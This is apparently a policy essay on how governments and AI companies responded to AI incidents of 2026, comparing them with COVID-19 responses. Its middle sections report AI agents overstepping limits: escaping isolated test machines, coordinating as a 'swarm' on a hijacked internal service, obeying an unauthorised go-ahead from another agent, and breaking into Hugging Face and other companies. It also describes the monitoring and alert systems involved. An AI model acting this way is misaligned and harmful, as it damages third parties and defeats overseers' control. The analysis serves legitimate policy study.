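Suppose a government bans any training run larger than today's, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed every year. A system that now needs 10 times the limit, the low end of the commenter's range, would fit under it after 3.3 years. One that needs 100 times the limit, the high end, would fit after 6.6 years. If the requirement halved every six months, the ban would last half as long. These rates are illustrative, but the resulting times fit the commenter's estimate of several years at most. China's zero-COVID policy failed in a similar way when the more transmissible Omicron variant arrived.

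The government could lower the limit as algorithms improved. Halving it every year would keep the dangerous system out of reach in this example, but after ten years the limit would be about a thousandth of the original. It could then cover ordinary companies and universities, which would be much harder to inspect, and much more likely to object, than the operators of a few huge data centres.

Algorithms might also improve more slowly under a ban. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs. If much of past progress came from such algorithms, researchers who could not scale up training would find fewer improvements. Davidson is unsure how important this effect is, and counts it as evidence against the effect that METR found no foreseeable bottleneck at Anthropic.

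The same METR investigation is a reason to think that a late ban would be weaker than an early one. Davidson takes it to show that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not held it back. If a ban covered only training, companies could still use their existing models to develop better algorithms, and those models would be better at this the longer governments had waited. To stay effective, the ban would also have to limit the computing power companies use for AI research, including experiments far smaller than the training runs it was meant to stop.

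## How governments have responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, anyone predicting how governments would react to visible AI harm had to rely on comparisons with pandemics, reactor accidents and bank failures. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. By September, three more developers had confirmed similar cases. Nobody died, and Congress has so far passed no law in response.

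### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which stores AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and admitted its part the next day, calling the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). For five days, the public could see the harm and knew that AI had caused it, but did not know which developer to blame.

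OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. The company was measuring how well its models could break into software, and had left out many of the safeguards in customers' versions to see the models' full ability. The models were supposed to work on isolated virtual computers with no internet access. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

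The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents, copies of the models working on their own, rarely gave up on these. They turned a shared internal service into a message board where they swapped discoveries and divided up the work, and some described themselves as a "swarm". The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those they discussed there. They found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they took four private collections of code and a limited amount of other internal data.

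Some agents read the message board, recognised what was happening as hacking and refused to take part. One hesitated until another agent posted a go-ahead that it had no authority to give. The effort was also pointless, because most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, the company found that agents had taken over the shared service. It repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, because the leaders handling the problem did not understand why the message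 board mattered. OpenAI stopped the tests after another alert on 19 July.

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and that last alert, roughly as long as most governments took to act on COVID-19. Prevention would have taken fairly little effort here too. OpenAI estimates that its models are over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's normal settings. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own estimates, and it improved the monitoring with hindsight.

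### Similar cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the tests to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

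CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

OpenAI's agents got past barriers built to contain them, whereas in Anthropic's four cases the barrier was missing. Getting past a barrier is more worrying, because fixing a configuration mistake would not prevent it. But all these incidents happened during testing, which most AI laws and bills treat more leniently than the use of a finished product.

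### What governments did

The table lists the main official responses up to 5 December 2026. A voluntary measure is one that participants can ignore without a legal penalty.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | The White House says it is monitoring the break-in | Statement only |
| 23 July | Two members of the House introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed |
| August | The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models take effect | Binding, but the EU passed the law in 2024 |
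| 4 August | The White House shows AI companies a framework for vetting new models | Voluntary and unpublished |
| 14 September | President Trump calls the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" | Statement only |
| September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed |
| Mid-September | Senator John Kennedy puts forward a bill requiring an off switch | Proposed |
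| 25 September | The United States and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign an accord on safety controls and audits | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Senator Ted Cruz blocks quick passage of Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill | Proposed |
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | Voluntary |
| 23 November | The UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework within a year | Proposed |
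| Early December | Congress has three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models | Proposed |

The White House had started to take AI safety more seriously before the July break-in. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements in May for the government to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Not everything the administration did after the break-in was therefore a reaction to it.

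The White House's first reaction was mild. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 July that officials were watching the situation. On 4 August they met AI companies to discuss a framework for vetting advanced models before release. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. The public therefore cannot tell what tests a model must pass, or whether any model has failed.

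Trump then dismissed the danger, claiming that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies agreed to have robust internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord says it may "over time" make sense to turn these steps into law.

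Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what it covers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The White House did, however, make one of the promises specific by setting a deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors.

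The Trump administration has been willing to act against a company it distrusts, but not to restrict the whole industry. ABC News reports that the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump cited his treatment of Anthropic as proof that he could handle the risks.

In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside the two companies knew of the break-in. Lieu and Moran were acting as what John Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, people who already have a proposal when a problem gets public attention.

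As worded, however, the bill may not cover the July break-in that its sponsors cite. Developers would have to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only if they happened outside "structured testing". The break-in began inside a structured test, so a developer could argue that the bill would not require a report.

Interest revived in early September, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their own products could threaten humanity's existence. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes several bills with sponsors from both parties. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, and wrote that the hacking had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. Representatives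 Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte were promoting a broader bill, the Frontier Act.

Of all the proposals, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a lockdown, because it would stop work across an entire industry. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI far beyond human ability, along with systems that have certain listed warning signs. Reason, which opposes the bill, described these provisions in its November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. By then, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

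None of these bills has passed. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have allowed the government to block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September.

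That same day Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Cruz objected. Mark (2026) says in a markets blog post, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*, that Kennedy's attempt to speed up his off-switch bill had also failed. Cruz was negotiating a different safety bill and said he was frustrated that it had not moved, so his objection does not show that he opposes all regulation.

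**California and Europe.** The existing binding rules predate the incidents and would have done little about them. In June 2025, a group of experts convened by California's governor recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents. The state passed a law along these lines that September. But most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a break-in that hurt nobody.

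The EU AI Act has a similar gap. It does not cover testing before a model goes on the market, and the main model in the July break-in was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell. The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator might argue that the test met that description once the agents reached Hugging Face, but OpenAI could reply that it had meant to keep them isolated.

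ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said that AI must develop under human control. Eleven days earlier, Trump had told his followers that Xi was promising to do nothing that would hinder AI. After the summit, Trump played down the channel, saying "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading". The channel appears to depend on goodwill, unlike the conventions that followed Chernobyl.

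Signatories to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. France and Canada signed it, but the United States and China did not. Of the four developers with known break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported a safety group's criticism of the agreement in November 2026 (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

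UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to agree by November 2027 on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A year would be very fast for a treaty, since the pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate. But it would still be slow relative to AI progress, because the length of tasks AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year.

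### What the companies did themselves

OpenAI reacted more strongly than any government. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running advanced models on research machines where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once it was safe enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

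OpenAI now monitors much more of its training and testing, using about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. These alerts are a small version of the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought AI would never have, but only OpenAI receives them.

A second reason for the pause was that OpenAI had decided on 7 August that a coming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may be the first leading developer to slow one of its own models for such a reason. OpenAI halted the rollout of another new model on 28 September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress sometimes means not training a model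 at all.

These steps fit the idea that developers will be careful when they fear their own system, but they were short. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows by about 9% in two weeks. A model with the Astra name, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by mid-November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, still thought the pause was a good sign, and argued that a delay should last as long as a developer needs to meet a reasonable standard of safety.

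Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February, when it withdrew a promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It did so partly because of what would happen if one developer paused while others continued. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in an essay published on 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. Altman agreed that slowing down was worthwhile despite the drawbacks and wanted the government to help with international coordination. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, thinks such fears are overblown, but his company would sell fewer chips if development slowed.

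Even talking about a joint slowdown carries a legal risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

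In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. The lawsuit may fail, but companies that were already reluctant to pause alone now have a reason to worry about pausing together. A government order to slow down would remove most of that problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing among themselves.

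### How the public reacted

An October poll by AP-NORC found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. A campaign called Team Human has begun demanding an international agreement to slow its development. People in both parties are also fighting the construction of data centres near their homes.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the midterm elections in November. The law firm WilmerHale reported that month in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda.

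Transformer, a publication about AI policy, was more cautious in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also from November. It judged that few people had voted on the basis of AI, except in some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups backed by the AI industry did badly, and groups that favour safety rules did well. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. These results are weak evidence of a reaction to the break-ins, since the main campaign issues had little to do with AI escaping human control.

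Wei Dai's prediction that AI risk would become politicised looks partly right. Trump called demands for limits a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and compared them to warnings about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He rejected the danger before there were any strong measures against it, whereas the partisan gap in America during the pandemic widened after the first strong measures.

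Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, reports that Democrats generally favour stricter rules but that both parties are divided internally. Among Republicans, Hawley, Kennedy, Moran and Obernolte all want some kind of AI law. These divisions could change quickly once a bill reaches Trump's desk and Republicans have to choose between supporting it and supporting him.

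### Still February 2020, or a warning already wasted

One interpretation is that the world is now in something like February 2020. Experts have raised the alarm, officials say they are monitoring the situation, and governments prefer advice to rules. Martin expected a period like this before attitudes suddenly changed. Trump used the word "hoax" then too, calling Democrats' criticism of his handling of the virus "their new hoax" on 28 February 2020, two weeks before he declared a national emergency. A president's dismissal of a danger is therefore poor evidence of what he will do once it is close.

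On the other interpretation, the warning has come and governments have failed to act on it. Blame was unusually easy to assign, because OpenAI admitted what its models had done and called the incident a "warning shot". Three other companies then had similar accidents. Some of the industry's most powerful executives asked for government oversight, which restaurant owners and airlines never did in 2020. Soares could fairly say that if a government will not regulate an industry whose leaders are asking for it, it is unlikely to do so when they object.

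The timing seems to support this pessimistic view. Between OpenAI's admission on 21 July and 5 December, 137 days passed. By 16 May 2020, 137 days after the Wuhan bulletin, governments had confined billions of people and many were already reopening.

But the virus was growing much faster. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI can complete grew by a factor of about 2.4 in those 137 days. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows that much in less than four days. Governments have hardly had time to react relative to the growth of the threat. Four and a half months is also a short time to draft a bill and hold a vote, especially with an election in the middle. Solender notes that Congress passed major laws on infrastructure and computer chips after the crises of 2020 and early 2021, and those took until November 2021 and the summer of 2022.

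A more basic difficulty is that nobody died in the July break-in. Hospitals filled with COVID patients before most governments locked down, whereas the break-in left a few companies with lost data and weeks of repairs to their systems. Almost everyone else carried on as before. The voluntary measures so far resemble the international response to the Three Mile Island accident, which also killed nobody at the time. By contrast, Congress passed its first major gun safety law in decades in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

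Both interpretations therefore predict roughly what has happened, so it should change people's minds only slightly. Some invented figures can illustrate this. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, and that the chance of no new binding law within five months of a harmless accident is 80% if the hopeful one is right and 95% if the pessimistic one is. Seeing no law then lowers the probability of the hopeful one only from 50% to about 46% (0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95)). It should change people's minds much more if an AI system kills a hundred people and governments still do nothing binding. If the chance of that inaction were 20% under the hopeful interpretation and 80% under the pessimistic one, the probability of the hopeful one would fall from 50% to 20%.

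The fact that nobody died is only a partial excuse, because if governments react only to deaths, the hopeful view depends on AI killing some people before it can kill a great many. The virus killed a few people first because every outbreak starts small, but AI might not if the harm jumps suddenly at some threshold.

### Events that would tell the two apart

The clearest test would be a deadly accident that investigators quickly trace to an AI system, such as a break-in like July's at a hospital or power grid. If Martin is right, several governments would impose costly measures within weeks, perhaps withdrawing models or ordering a halt to training, and others would copy them. If the pessimists are right, the response would be another accord, or a dispute over whether the AI or the victim's own security was to blame. An attack by a criminal using AI would be a poorer test, because governments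 could simply punish the criminal.

Some less dramatic tests will come sooner. One is whether a company that misses the deadline for hiring an auditor faces any consequences. Another is what the new Congress does after it meets in January 2027. If it passes one of the three December bills and Trump signs it, governments will have done better than Martin expected, because they will have acted before any deaths. If the bills fail, that will be slight evidence against his view if there has been no further incident, and much stronger evidence if there has been a second, worse break-in.

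Amodei's warning can also be checked, because the 6 to 12 months he gave run from March to September 2027. If a swarm of agents did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in that time, it would harm far more people than were harmed in July, even if nobody died. Voters would lose access to their bank accounts and their work. A government that still offered only voluntary measures after that could no longer say the public had not noticed.

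The next serious incident in China or the United States will be a test of cooperation between states. If the country where it happened used the new channel to warn the other within days, that would be better than most states managed in early 2020. The channel's only purpose is to deliver such warnings, so it would have failed if the other country learned of the incident from the news.
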